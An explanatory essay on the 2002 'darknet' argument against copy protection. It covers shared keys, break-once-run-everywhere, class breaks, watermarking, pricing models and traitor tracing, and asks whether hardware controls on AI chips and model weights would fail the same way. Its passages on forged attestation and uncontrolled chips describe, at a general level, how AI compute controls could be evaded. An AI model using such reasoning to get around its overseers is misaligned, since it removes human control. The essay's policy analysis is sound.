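# The darknet argument: does copy protection, or an AI safety regime, fail once a single copy escapes?

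## Copy protection, keys and the ways a break can spread

The darknet argument is that copy protection cannot work for anything sold to the public in large numbers. Copy protection, usually called digital rights management (DRM), lets customers use films, music, games and software while preventing them from copying these works freely. According to the argument, someone among thousands or millions of customers will extract an unprotected copy, and file-sharing networks will carry it to whoever wants it. The protection on the remaining copies will then inconvenience only the people who paid. Four Microsoft engineers, Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002).

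The reasoning might apply well beyond films and songs. If governments tried to control dangerous AI systems with locks in the hardware, one stolen model, or one chip with a broken lock, might defeat their scheme just as one leaked film defeats a studio's. Whether the comparison holds depends on what gets out when a lock breaks, and the possibilities are easiest to see with the locks on films and music.

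### How copy protection works

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a key, a long number that reverses the scrambling. A publisher can therefore send an encrypted film through any channel. The customer's device (a disc player, a phone, a program on a computer) holds a key or fetches one after the purchase. The film comes with a licence, a machine-readable list of permitted uses. Biddle and colleagues mention some terms the industry was exploring in 2002, such as playing a work once, playing it on three particular machines, or using a program for an hour. When the customer presses play, the device checks the request against the licence, decrypts the film and sends the picture to the screen, without giving the customer access to the key or the decrypted file.

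Copy protection is difficult because it has to work on a device in the customer's home. According to Biddle and colleagues, the system must stop the customer from removing the encryption and passing the file to a friend, cloning the protection system onto another machine, breaking the terms of the licence, or separating the licence from the work.

Copy protection is harder to achieve than ordinary encryption. A bank encrypts a statement so that the account holder can read it and strangers can't. A film publisher has to let a customer watch the film while stopping that same customer from copying it, and the key is in the customer's home. Freedom to Tinker, a blog on technology policy, compared this to an armoured truck making a delivery to a bank that a criminal controls. Someone has to open the truck at the bank, and the armour gives no protection after that.

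Designers respond by making the key hard to find and the device hard to tamper with. How hard this is depends on what they are protecting. Biddle and colleagues thought it more tractable to tie a computer program to one machine than to protect a song, because the program only has to resist tampering, while a device that plays songs must also keep a secret. (More tractable did not mean solved. They added that every software scheme on the market up to then had fallen.)

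The number of devices that share a secret also matters. A satellite television company broadcasts a single signal, so at some level every subscriber's box needs the same key, possibly in millions of homes. Such a key is called a global secret, because anyone who extracts it from one box can use it to break all of them. The companies limited the damage by changing keys every few seconds. Biddle and colleagues observed that a company's exposure to piracy grows in proportion to the number of customers who share a key. On their reasoning, a cable company was safer than a satellite company because it could more cheaply send different signals to different groups of customers.

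The alternative to a shared key is a per-device key, which exists on only one device. It limits what a thief learns and makes revocation practical. If the publisher can work out which device leaked, it can cut that device off from future films without affecting any others. Revoking a key shared by a million boxes would cut off a million households. Vendors also expected breaks, so they built systems they could update after sale, but neither updates nor revocation can protect a film that has already leaked.

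### The 2002 paper and its reception

Biddle and his co-authors presented their paper in Washington on 18 November 2002, at a workshop on digital rights management that the Association for Computing Machinery held alongside its conference on computer and communications security (ACM 2002). In a footnote on the first page, they stated that the opinions were their own and not necessarily Microsoft's.

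The darknet paper drew much of its attention because it came from Microsoft researchers. *DarkNet*, a post on the Princeton technology-policy blog CITP Blog, judged the argument compelling but far from new, since independent security experts had agreed on its claims for several years. The post attributed the buzz partly to the fact that Microsoft had until then taken a pro-DRM position. Industry researchers had tended to leave criticism of DRM out of their conference talks to keep their employers happy, and to speak more bluntly over dinner afterwards. *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a report on the Linux news site LWN later that month, also found little new in the paper and suspected that the Microsoft affiliation explained the wider hearing.

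The paper was also odd given Microsoft's own plans. Two days after the workshop, Boing Boing (2002) contrasted its pessimism with the company's promotion of Palladium, a project to enforce protection in the hardware of personal computers. Biddle was working on Palladium himself, and TechRadar later described him as having helped to formulate the encryption on DVDs. His work on copy protection is a reason to believe that the authors knew the engineering and meant what they wrote. It does little to support their prediction about how films and songs would fare in the market.

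Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" to mean all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital works, though the word has since come to suggest anonymous websites. They stressed that the darknet is not a separate physical network. It includes file-sharing programs, copied CDs and DVDs, passwords shared by email, and even floppy disks and tapes passed by hand among friends, the "sneaker net" of the years before the mid-1990s. They based the idea on three assumptions, about leaks, people's willingness to copy and fast connections.

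Not everyone liked the term "darknet". In a review of J. D. Lasica's book *Darknet*, Bruen (2005) thought it a mistake to define such networks by copyright infringement when their most noticeable feature is that they are private to a chosen few. According to the CITP Blog post, the name wrongly suggests that a legitimate internet is neatly separated from a criminal one, when people use the same tools to send stolen software to a neighbour and baby pictures to grandparents. Neither complaint undermines the argument, which depends only on copies moving easily from person to person. But because lawful and unlawful uses overlap, anyone who tries to shut the darknet down will also disrupt a good deal of lawful traffic.

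### What gets out when a protection system breaks

"One break is enough" can describe quite different events. A record company might store a hit song in an excellent digital vault, with different keys on every customer's machine, only for one customer to extract the song and put it online. The computer scientist David Wagner (2002) used roughly this example on a cryptography mailing list, in a thread called *Cryptogram*, to argue that the damage is already complete at that point. The customer has learned nothing about the keys on other machines and doesn't need to, because anyone can now copy the song. Security engineers call this pattern "break once, run everywhere", or BORE.

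Wagner was answering Biddle, and their exchange shows how easily people can end up arguing about different things on this subject. A correspondent had asked how Palladium could claim to resist BORE attacks if a decrypted song could leave the vault and play anywhere. Biddle (2002) considered the system BORE resistant because "Your hack on your machine won't let you learn the secrets on my machine". He conceded that a hardware attack could still extract everything from the attacked machine, and that using the system to guard global secrets would weaken it. Wagner replied that nobody can judge resistance without looking at the application, and that some applications, including DRM, are fundamentally fragile.

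They agreed on the facts. Biddle had in mind secrets that differ from one machine to the next. If each of a million computers stores its owner's medical records, someone who breaks into one gets one set of records. A hit song is the same on every machine, so it is a global secret however carefully the keys are arranged.

A break can also provide a way to open other people's devices. Someone who breaks a satellite box can publish the key instead of recording and publishing the programmes, and anyone with the signal and suitable equipment can then watch without paying. As Biddle put it, "Rather than having to hand someone data, you could hand them keys". A key is tiny, so it is easier to pass around than a film, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the data in its protected form.

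Biddle and colleagues called this kind of spread "break once, break everywhere", or BOBE. They assumed that somebody would break individual devices and asked what would follow. A system is BOBE-weak if the people who break one device can give all other owners of that type a way to break theirs, and BOBE-strong if the knowledge from one device is no use on another. Their example of weakness was the DVD system, because the method for breaking it spread across websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. A system of home computers would be BOBE-strong if breaking one machine gave no help with the next. A film could still spread from such a system to the whole world, because anyone who breaks a single machine can copy every work it is able to play.

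Devices can share a flaw as well as a key. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, used door locks as an example. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and picking one does not guarantee success with another of the same design. But someone who finds a design flaw in the electronic locks on hotel rooms may be able to make a card that opens every door, put the technique into software and give the software to people with no skill. Schneier calls this sort of vulnerability a class break because it breaks an entire class of systems at once.

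A single break can affect a large number of locks. In 2024 security researchers disclosed that they could open several models of Saflok, a line of hotel locks from the Swiss maker Dormakaba. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024) reports that Saflok systems were on 3 million doors, in 13,000 properties across 131 countries. These figures measure how widely the product line was installed, not how many burglaries occurred, but a locksmith working door by door could not threaten nearly that many doors.

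The usual security term for the failure of a BOBE-weak system is a "class break", and a shared key is one possible cause. A shared flaw is a separate danger, because giving each device its own key offers no protection if every device guards its key equally badly. The remedy also differs, since a maker may be able to repair a flaw with an update if the devices can receive one. Schneier compared the change in risk to the difference between house fires, which strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, and floods, which strike every home or none. He added that attackers, unlike floods, study the defences and adapt to them.

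### Models, chips and the controls on them

A trained AI model consists mostly of model weights, a file of numbers that the training process adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The file may be big (a trillion numbers at one byte each fill about a terabyte, or some two hundred ordinary DVDs), but it copies perfectly. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers use the model without holding a copy. This difference matters for the analogy because unpublished weights look more like an industrial secret than like a DVD, and Biddle and colleagues confined their argument to works in mass distribution, setting aside military and industrial secrets.

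An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for training and running large AI models. The largest models need many such chips working together, usually in a data centre. Chips are physical goods, so a person who has one cannot copy it as they could copy a model's weights.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it is and what software it runs. The device signs with a key stored inside it, so someone far away can check that the statement came from that key. The idea predates AI chips. AARG!Anonymous (2002), a pseudonymous poster questioning Biddle about the cryptography in Palladium, sketched a chip that generates its own key pair and never releases the secret key. Some authority then issues a certificate for the public key, and others trust the chip's statements because of that certificate. The poster wrote "(who?)" beside the authority, which is a fair question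 about any such scheme. Attestation also depends on the secret key staying secret, since an owner who extracts it can sign false statements in that chip's name.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip or its enclosure that reports on, limits or blocks certain uses. It might report the chip's approximate location, prevent the chip from linking with more than a certain number of others, or stop it from working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. As with a DVD player, the owner holds the device that is supposed to restrain them. Some chips, called unenforced chips, will not be controlled by such a scheme because they predate it, were smuggled past it, or come from a maker that does not take part.

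The 2002 argument raises two questions. Does one escaped copy defeat copy protection for films, music and games, or can protection be worth having even if it will certainly break? Would an AI safety regime enforced in hardware fail for the same reason if a model's weights escaped, if someone broke the controls on one chip, or if some chips never had any controls?

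## The case that one escaped copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues assume that some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy, that users will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link users to one another. If all three assumptions hold, a copy that leaks from one user will reach the rest, however well the publisher protected the copies it sold.

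### The three assumptions

The first assumption puts an unprotected copy into circulation. It can hold even if ordinary customers have no idea how to get around the protection, because a handful of experts is enough. Suppose that each customer has only a one in 100,000 chance of extracting a film, independently of the others. If a million people buy the film, about ten of them will extract it on average, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. (Real customers are not independent, since they swap tips and tools, but that hardly helps the publisher.)

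Better encryption would not solve the publisher's problem. Freedom to Tinker's *More on Unbreakable DRM* points out that unbreakable codes do exist. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that one of them, the one-time pad, is unbreakable. But a player still has to decrypt the film in the customer's home, and capturing the decrypted version may not cost much. Biddle and colleagues estimated in 2002 that a cable or satellite subscriber needed about $100 of equipment to record and share programmes.

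In 2002, there was rather little past experience to support the first assumption. According to the darknet paper itself, existing protection systems typically held for months to years, but most of them had guarded works of little interest that people could also get unprotected. The paper gave only one exception, the DVD system, which fits the assumption well. It guarded valuable films and was broken very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections made films practical to share.

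Works can also leak before anyone has put a lock on them. Byers, Cranor and colleagues (2003), in *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process*, found that consumers copying DVDs were a minor source of unauthorised films compared with insiders. According to Seltzer in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, they attributed more than three-quarters of the leaks to insiders, and many of these leaks happened before the DVD release. No lock on the DVD could have prevented those early leaks. But a studio can watch its staff and suppliers much more closely than it can watch the public, and Byers and colleagues recommended ways to tighten security. Those measures would help the studio only until the DVD went on sale to the public.

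The second assumption is about motive. Biddle and colleagues wrote that users will copy what is "possible and interesting" to copy, which leaves out conscience and fear of the law. Both matter to some people. One reader who commented on *Microsoft examines the Darknet* described deleting a large collection of music and video files after thinking about jail and lawyers' bills. A single anecdote can't show how common such people are, but the argument doesn't need everyone to copy. Biddle and colleagues also allowed for the law in another way, by treating legal action as something that removes computers and connections from the network.

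The third assumption, that users have fast connections, explains why copies spread quickly. It was only partly true in 2002, when most people still used 56-kilobit-per-second modems. A four-megabyte song took about ten minutes to download, and a 700-megabyte film took more than a day. Biddle and colleagues therefore thought that file-sharing served music lovers very well, but that only someone very determined or very short of money would download a film, since renting one cost a few dollars.

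### What a darknet needs

Biddle and colleagues describe how copies move using a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is a user or a user's computer. An arrow runs from Alice to Bob if Bob can copy works from Alice, and labels on the arrow can record the connection's capacity, delay and availability. Each point also has a library of works, a set of requests it makes and a set of requests it satisfies.

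The arrows have directions because sharing is often one-sided. If Bob downloads songs and never offers any, he has arrows coming in and none going out. A leaked film can spread along the arrows from the leaker, and in a well-connected network it can reach nearly everyone. This is the core of the claim that one copy is enough, since a second leak of the same film adds hardly anyone to the audience, although it may reach some people sooner.

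Arrows alone don't make a working network. Biddle and colleagues list five requirements, which they note are much the same as those of a lawful distributor:

1. Injection: a way to put new works into the network.
2. Transmission: a network that carries copies to users.
3. Rendering devices: players and computers, found everywhere, on which people can watch, hear or run the works.
4. Search: a way for users to find what they want.
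5. Storage: somewhere to keep works for long periods.

Once many users have stored copies of a film, the person who first leaked it no longer has to supply everyone, and so runs less risk of exposure.

Stopping the copying means removing at least one of the five things the network needs. Publishers use copy protection to prevent or delay injection. By 2002, their lawyers had mostly targeted search and, to a lesser extent, transmission. Some in the industry also wanted to take away the rendering devices by requiring every player to refuse unlicensed works.

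### From hand-passed discs to Gnutella

Before the mid-1990s, copies were easy to introduce into the sneaker net of tapes and floppy disks, because most works had weak protection or none. But people could find only what their friends owned, and a copy might take days or weeks to arrive. Prosecutors brought some cases against people who sold copies, but nobody seriously threatened the sharing itself. Biddle and colleagues suggest this was because sharing among friends did too little commercial damage to be worth the trouble and was hard to observe.

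By 1998 people were putting large collections of compressed MP3 files on central internet servers. Storage had become cheap, home computers could play music, and ordinary web search engines could find a song anywhere in the world. The servers solved the problems of search and delay, but they concentrated storage in a few conspicuous places. Universities, companies and internet providers ran many of them, often without meaning to host pirated music. Copyright holders sent these operators letters demanding removal and sued in a few cases, and the servers soon fell out of mainstream use.

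Napster, which appeared in 1999, left the songs on users' own machines. This spread storage and transmission, which had made central servers easy targets, across a huge number of homes. But Napster still kept a central index of who had which song, and copyright holders attacked that index. A court first ordered Napster to refuse certain searches, such as those for the band Metallica, and later to police its network for all copyrighted works. As the library shrank, so did the number of users. "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" concludes from this that a bigger library attracts more users, who bring more works and more capacity, and that the same feedback works in reverse when the library shrinks.

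Gnutella distributed the index too. It was an open protocol for which anyone could write a program, and nobody ran it the way Napster's owners ran Napster. A user who knew the address of one or a few participants could in principle reach all the others. Gnutella also had substantial lawful uses, which in the authors' view put it in a legal position similar to that of email.

But Gnutella was less decentralized in practice than its design implied. Measurements showed that a tiny fraction of machines supplied most of the files, because most users downloaded without sharing. Biddle and colleagues attributed this partly to selfishness and partly to slow home connections. Sharing songs over a modem was a sacrifice, while one fast line of the kind universities had could carry about as much as a thousand modems. Users who shared were not anonymous either, and anyone, including a lawyer, could trace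 a shared file to its source. So storage and search became targets again, because they relied on a few users who shared large libraries. Companies and universities could shut down the machines on their own networks, and copyright holders were already threatening individuals, whom internet providers helped to identify.

The behavior of Gnutella users bears on the second assumption. Most were happy to take copies but much less willing to share them. The darknet can survive this because one generous user can supply many who don't share, but when fewer people share, copyright holders have fewer people to find.

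"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" predicted that networks with a worldwide index would continue to face severe legal setbacks, and left open whether such an index could last. But it argued that, of the five requirements, the law could remove only the index. It predicted that if the index went, people would go back to sharing among friends, with far better equipment. Students in a dormitory would share with each other, and each would also belong to a family, a circle of old school friends and perhaps a workplace. Songs would pass between groups through people who belonged to both. Encryption would make the sharing hard to observe as long as nobody shared with strangers. The paper acknowledged that such networks would serve users less well than a worldwide one, but for the most popular songs and films a person would need only a few well-supplied friends.

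### How fast a copy spreads

The 2002 paper by Biddle and colleagues concludes that whether one copy is enough depends on how efficiently the darknet spreads it. At one extreme, an infinitely efficient darknet delivers any work instantly to everyone who wants it, so a single leak makes even sophisticated protection useless. At the other extreme, people share only within small groups that have no contact with one another, and even weak protection is highly effective.

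These extremes give very different results for the film with a million customers and about ten leaks. On an infinitely efficient darknet, any one leak supplies everybody. If the customers live in sealed groups of 50, the ten leaks supply at most 500 people, and everyone else has to buy the film or go without. A BOBE-weak system, in which a break on one device would open all the others, can do well in sealed groups because neither the film nor the method of breaking the system can leave the group.

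Neither extreme existed in 2002, and "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" calls the cases in between the interesting ones. Copies spread in these cases, but slow connections, delays or the lack of a worldwide index hold them up. If the number of people holding a film doubles every day, 20 doublings turn one copy into 1,048,576, so the film reaches a million people in 20 days. If the number doubles every month, it takes 20 months. One copy is eventually enough in both networks, but the first would seriously harm a studio that earns most of a film's income in the first few months, while the second might barely affect it.

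By the same arithmetic, a publisher gains little by reducing the number of leaks. The time a film takes to reach N people from a single copy is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ N. If a thousand copies leak instead of one, the film skips only about the first ten doublings. A protection system that stops 999 leaks out of 1,000 delays the film by about ten days on the daily network and about ten months on the monthly one. The benefit of the protection depends heavily on the speed of the network, which the protection's designers do not control.

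Steady doubling is a simplification. Spread slows as a work runs out of new people to reach, and it slows further if most people who receive a copy keep it to themselves. A good search engine speeds it up by letting thousands of people fetch a file from the same few machines on the day it appears, without a chain of friends. Biddle and colleagues gave no figures for the rate, but wrote that studies of the "diffusion constant" of different darknets would be highly useful. Without a measured rate, the paper is much stronger on where a leaked copy can go than on how soon it gets there.

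### Detectors in every device

Since some copies will always leak, a publisher might try to stop people from playing them. The method under discussion in 2002 was watermarking. The publisher hides a mark in a song or film, and a detector in each player looks for it. A player that finds the mark might demand a licence or refuse to make another copy. The legal scholar Samuelson reported in *DRM {and, or, vs.} the Law* (2003) that some copyright industries wanted the law to make such technology compulsory. Biddle and colleagues cited a bill by Senator Fritz Hollings as a step in that direction.

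Their first objection was that nobody would choose a player with a detector, because its only difference from a rival without one is that it can't play some of the things its owner wants to play. Manufacturers would therefore have no reason to build it unless the law forced them. Ordinary copy protection doesn't have this drawback, because a computer that supports it can still play anything from the darknet and can also play purchased works.

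A law could answer that objection by banning the rival players, but the authors thought that compulsory detectors would still fail. People could remove the watermarks or make them unreadable, and the authors knew of no watermarking system that withstood even simple changes to a file. Freedom to Tinker reported from the 2002 workshop that attendees were especially sceptical about watermarking, and that one speaker had described a simple attack that apparently defeated nearly every leading method.

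The detectors would also need a secret key, and in most schemes the detectors in millions of homes would all hold the same one. Biddle and colleagues thought it naive to expect such a key to stay secret for long, and once it leaked, the darknet would distribute it as efficiently as it distributes songs.

The owner of a personal computer can replace a detector made of software. A detector built into a sound or video card is harder to remove, but the manufacturer can't easily repair it after someone defeats it. "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" predicted that such hardware would become ineffective "within days of deployment", while customers expect to keep a card for years. The public would be paying for parts that no longer did anything, and the paper argued that making people replace them would be both intrusive and impractical. It concluded that compulsory detectors were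 doomed. "Days" was a guess, but the objection holds even if the defence lasts months, so long as people keep the hardware for much longer.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" was somewhat more favorable to fingerprinting, in which the seller puts a different hidden mark in each customer's copy. The mark doesn't prevent copying, but if the file turns up on a darknet, the seller can read the mark and identify the buyer. Only the seller needs the secret for reading the marks, so it isn't stored in customers' homes, where someone could steal it. The paper predicted that people would feel uneasy about sharing a file that might contain their identity. However, a buyer who obtains several differently marked copies can seriously damage the marks, and marking every copy separately costs money. At the time, no court had accepted such a mark as evidence of a crime. The paper left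 open whether fingerprinting would deter anyone.

### Selling against free copies

If leaked copies will be available for free anyway, the seller has to compete with them. Biddle and colleagues argue that protection makes this harder. An unprotected song sold on a website is at least as useful as the free version, but a protected one restricts what the buyer can do with it. On this reasoning, better protection drives customers away, and a seller will probably earn more without it. The seller has to compete on the darknet's own terms, which Biddle and colleagues describe as "convenience and low cost rather than additional security".

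The authors' evidence came from software. Programs that required a dongle (a small piece of hardware plugged into the computer to prove ownership) had lost sales to unprotected programs and to cracked versions of themselves, and some users had refused to upgrade to copy-protected versions. The authors gave no sales figures, so it is hard to tell how large these losses were. They considered the threat smaller in some markets. Companies mostly try to obey the law and will police their own networks, so businesses that sell to them have less to fear than those that sell to teenagers. Films were safer than songs for the time being because their files were larger.

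The business advice holds only if a free copy is easy to get when the customer wants to buy. If protection delays the free copy by a few months, a seller might think the delay is worth annoying some customers. Biddle and colleagues did not work out this trade-off, though their own remarks on slow networks give reason to.

### Felten's restatement and the speed bump

In a CITP Blog post on the paper, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten summarized the argument in three steps. First, nobody can stop file-sharing as long as people want to share files. Second, given widespread file-sharing, copy protection must be perfect, because a single uncontained copy lets anyone who wants to infringe do so. Felten called this step "break once, infringe anywhere". Third, there is little if any hope of making protection that good.

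Felten's version is easier to remember than the original, but it makes a stronger claim. Protection must be perfect if the first leaked copy is immediately available to everyone, as it would be on an infinitely efficient darknet. On a network where copies take 20 months to spread, imperfect protection may still be worth something. Felten was summarising a long paper in a paragraph, and in late 2002, when millions of people were using file-sharing programs with built-in search, his simplification was reasonable for music but less so for films.

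Some people in the industry, like the independent experts Felten mentioned, had reached the same view earlier. Almost two years before the darknet paper, Manasse (2001) declared enforcement-based rights management "moribund" in *Why Rights Management is Wrong (and What to Do Instead)*, a technical note from the computer maker Compaq. Manasse assumed that users would pay for works they liked, and proposed a licensing scheme modelled on shareware, which is software that people may try and pass around before paying.

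The year after the workshop, Haber, Horne and three colleagues at HP Labs reached a similar conclusion in *If Piracy Is the Problem, Is DRM the Answer?* (2003). They found that the content protection in DRM was not effective against piracy, given the technology of the time and of the foreseeable future. This conclusion covers only piracy, and sellers may want DRM for other reasons. Samuelson thought its main purpose was to change what consumers believe they are entitled to do with digital works. If she was right, a leaked copy would not by itself mean that DRM had failed.

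Defenders of copy protection in these years usually argued that it did not need to stop experts, only to be a speed bump that kept ordinary people honest. One contributor to a cryptography mailing list suggested that it was enough if 80 or 90 per cent of people could not break the protection. Botz (2003), in *DRM technology and policy*, replied that the 10 per cent who could break it would pass their copies to the 90 per cent who couldn't, and that the only way to prevent this was to attack people's connections with one another.

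Botz could have put it more strongly. If one person in ten can break a system, and skill is spread evenly, then more than 99 per cent of groups of 50 people contain somebody who can. Even if no copies passed between groups, the publisher would have almost no protection. The speed-bump defence works only if the skill is much rarer than its supporters assumed and copies travel slowly.

In 2004 the writer Cory Doctorow gave the best-known answer to the speed bump argument in his *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, to an audience that he said included co-authors of the darknet paper. The technical part of his answer was that he didn't need to know how to break the protection on a film, because he could use a search engine to find a copy from someone who did. He said anyone who hoped to fix this by locking the secrets into a computer's hardware should talk to those co-authors. In the paper's terms,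 Doctorow was assuming a darknet with good search, where only one person has to break the protection and it doesn't slow anyone else down.

The other part of Doctorow's argument was that the bump slows down honest users but not people who intend to share copies. "Keeping an honest user honest is like keeping a tall user tall", he said, and he told a story about a friend with three children. She bought *Toy Story* on DVD and tried to copy it onto tape, so that the children could ruin the tape instead of the disc. The protection spoiled her recording. A gadget costing about $10 would have got around it, but she didn't know such things existed. She had no intention of giving the film to anyone else. Doctorow expected that she would eventually discover file-sharing and download the next film.

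He said the darknet paper had predicted this. The paper has no story quite like hers, but its business argument implies that restrictions push paying customers toward free copies. Finding out how many people do this would take more data than one frustrated mother's experience. Her case does show that a speed bump can do harm even when it works, including to someone the seller had no reason to fear.

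### Secrets that few people hold

The first assumption also explains why Biddle and colleagues set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which do not usually go to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. Suppose again that each holder has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking. A film with a million buyers will almost certainly leak, but if only a hundred people hold a secret, the chance of any leak is about 1 in 1,000. The secret's owner also knows who those hundred people are and can vet, watch and punish them, which a film studio cannot do with its customers. A valuable secret may attract spies far more capable than the average film fan, so the chance per holder could be much higher than in this example.

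The other two assumptions don't depend on how many people originally had the work. If an industrial secret does leak, and many people find it interesting and have the means to use it, it can spread through the same networks as a song.

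## The case that imperfect protection is still worth having

A publisher is more likely to judge a protection system by its profit than by the darknet argument's standard, under which the system has failed once a copy escapes. Even a system that everyone expects to be broken might pay for itself if copying remains more expensive than buying, if the break comes after most customers have paid, or if the publisher can find the broken device and cut it off from later releases.

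### Making copying dearer than buying

Someone who wants a film can either pay for it or get around the protection. In *Digital Rights Management and the Pricing of Digital Products*, Park and Scotchmer (2004) assume that people buy whenever paying the price is less of a burden than circumvention, which can take time and bother as well as money. On this view, breakable protection still leads people to buy if defeating it is more trouble than paying the price, which the seller sets.

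In their model, people's valuations of the film are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a price p, the share of the public that values the film at more than p is 1 − p, and all of them buy it, so revenue is p(1 − p). Extra copies cost nothing to make. If nobody could copy the film, the seller would charge 1/2, half the public would buy it, and revenue would be 1/4.

Now suppose that anyone can get around the protection at a cost of e. If e is above 1/2, the seller still charges 1/2 and nobody copies. If e is below 1/2, customers would copy at any price above e, so the seller charges e. With e = 1/4, three quarters of the public buy the film, and revenue is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. This is three quarters of the monopoly revenue, even though the protection is only half as strong as the seller would need to charge the monopoly price, because the lower price brings in more customers.

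The seller also has to pay for the protection. In Park and Scotchmer's example, protection of strength 1/4 costs 1/80 and leaves a profit of 7/40, which is 70 per cent of the profit under free and perfect enforcement. Protection strong enough to support the monopoly price would cost 1/5 and leave only 1/20. The seller in this example therefore does better to choose the weaker system and cut the price.

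Park and Scotchmer add that a technical lock, unlike copyright, need never expire. A seller might therefore earn more over time from a lock and a low price than from perfectly enforced copyright. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, both the seller and the customers in their example gain if copyright would have lasted between about 18 and 24 years. Real copyright lasts much longer. The result also requires the cost of circumvention to stay at 1/4 for ever, which is hard to achieve when people keep attacking the lock.

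Some older software fits the model well. *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a textbook chapter on the history of copy protection, describes a stock-control program that the chapter's author worked on in 1981. Every few months it displayed a fault message telling the customer to ring technical support, which gave licensed customers a password and sent the others a salesperson. A customer who understood the trick could have defeated it easily, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who made the call as instructed. The chapter also describes how Borland undercut the price of compilers, which turn a programmer's text into something a computer can run. In 1983 a typical compiler cost about $500. Borland sold one for $49.95, and the chapter's author bought it after borrowing a friend's copy and liking it.

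The darknet reply is that most people never have to defeat the protection themselves. Park and Scotchmer rule this out by assumption. In their model, a person can circumvent the protection undetected, but can't put the film online or sell a circumvention tool, because the authorities would easily notice. That would mean trouble under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 American law that protects copy controls. But the method for breaking DVD protection spread even though the Act, as Biddle and colleagues noted, in principle made it a crime to develop it.

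The result changes if people can share copies. One expert pays e to break the protection, and everyone else pays only d, the cost of finding the expert's copy. The seller can't charge more than the smaller of e and d. If d is 1/50, revenue falls to about 0.02, or 8 per cent of the monopoly revenue, and making the lock a thousand times stronger doesn't help. Park and Scotchmer also consider customers whose circumvention costs differ, so that some copy while others buy. An expert who can copy for nothing costs the seller only one sale in that case, but might supply the whole market on a darknet.

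This objection weakens the case for locks more than it weakens the pricing advice. Finding a copy also takes effort and carries risk, so slow connections, bad search and fear of a lawsuit all raise d. If d is 1/10, a seller who charges 1/10 keeps 36 per cent of the monopoly revenue. So if sharing is possible, the model supports cutting prices and taking action against the networks, but gives little reason to buy stronger encryption.

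Park and Scotchmer also found that, even without any sharing, sellers who use the same protection system need a stronger one. If two sellers use separate systems, each system only has to cost more to break than one film costs to buy. If they use the same system, one break opens both films, so breaking it has to cost more than buying both. At a price of 1/4 per film, the required strength rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The sellers save by setting up one system instead of two, but each further increase in strength costs more than the last.

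Sellers who share a protection system may lower their prices to make it a less tempting target. Suppose two films don't compete with each other, and protection costs a fixed amount plus half the square of its strength. By Park and Scotchmer's formulas, sellers with separate systems charge 1/3 each, while sellers who share a system and set prices jointly charge 1/4 each. An industry standard that covers thousands of films is a far more tempting target than a system that covers two.

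### Holding until most customers have bought

Many works make most of their sales in their first weeks or months, so a publisher may be satisfied with copy protection that lasts that long. Let F(t) be the share of a work's lifetime sales that would normally happen in its first t months, and let q be the share of later sales that the publisher loses once free copies are easy to get. If free copies become easy to get after t months, the publisher loses q × (1 − F(t)) of the work's lifetime sales.

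Suppose that a film makes half of its remaining sales each month, and that once free copies appear, the studio loses a fifth of the sales still to come. If copies appear on the day of release, the studio loses 20 per cent of its sales. If protection delays them by three months, the loss falls to 2.5 per cent, so the delay saves 17.5 per cent of lifetime sales. For a reference book that sells steadily for ten years, the same delay saves only 0.5 per cent.

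Biddle and colleagues allowed for this defence when they discussed slow networks, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the delay lasts and how many sales it saves.

Supporters of the darknet argument have good reasons to expect protection to delay copying only briefly. Insiders sometimes leak a film before the protected version is on sale, in which case the protection causes no delay. The people who break protection also don't necessarily weigh the effort against the price of the work. According to *Copyright and DRM*, many hobbyists removed the protection from software for sport and competed to put unprotected versions online as soon as possible after launch. Stronger protection might only make the contest more interesting to them. Even customers with licences often got the unprotected versions, which were easier to back up and often more reliable.

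Once pirates have broken a system, later releases may get no delay. If one method opens every disc in a format, pirates can use it on a film released the following year as soon as the disc comes out. Protection can give every release a three-month delay only if pirates have to break it again for each one.

A test of the delay claim would need each work's release date, the date an easily usable free copy appeared, and weekly sales from release onward. Download counts wouldn't be enough, because many downloaders would never have bought the work. Comparing works that pirates broke early with works they broke late wouldn't be enough either, because the most popular works attract both more customers and more effort from pirates. A better test would be whether sales drop suddenly when the free copy appears, compared with sales of similar works of the same age whose protection still holds. Computer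 games suit this test if the date their protection was broken is public.

Such a test would measure only the benefit of delay. The publisher also pays for the protection and loses customers who dislike it, and that loss is harder to see because it starts on the first day. Comparing protected and unprotected releases could reveal it, as could checking whether sales rise when a publisher removes protection from an old title.

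The software industry's choices offer some evidence here, though it is ambiguous. *Copyright and DRM* reports that in the late 1980s vendors generally stopped trying to protect mass-market business programs, while game companies moved to consoles with protection in the hardware. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic if games sell faster than business software. But the chapter gives other reasons for the vendors' decision. Protection interfered with backups and with other programs, and some people who liked a pirated tool later bought it or persuaded their employer to buy it.

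### Tracing a leak to its source

A publisher that can identify the customer behind a leak can sue that customer or cut off their equipment. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed schemes to find the source of leaks from broadcasts and databases with many authorised users. A pay-television subscriber, for example, might extract the keys from a decoder and use them to build pirate decoders. If all subscribers have the same key, the broadcaster cannot tell from a pirate decoder who leaked it. Giving each subscriber a unique key would identify the culprit, but the broadcaster would then have to encrypt every programme's key separately for each of perhaps millions of subscribers.

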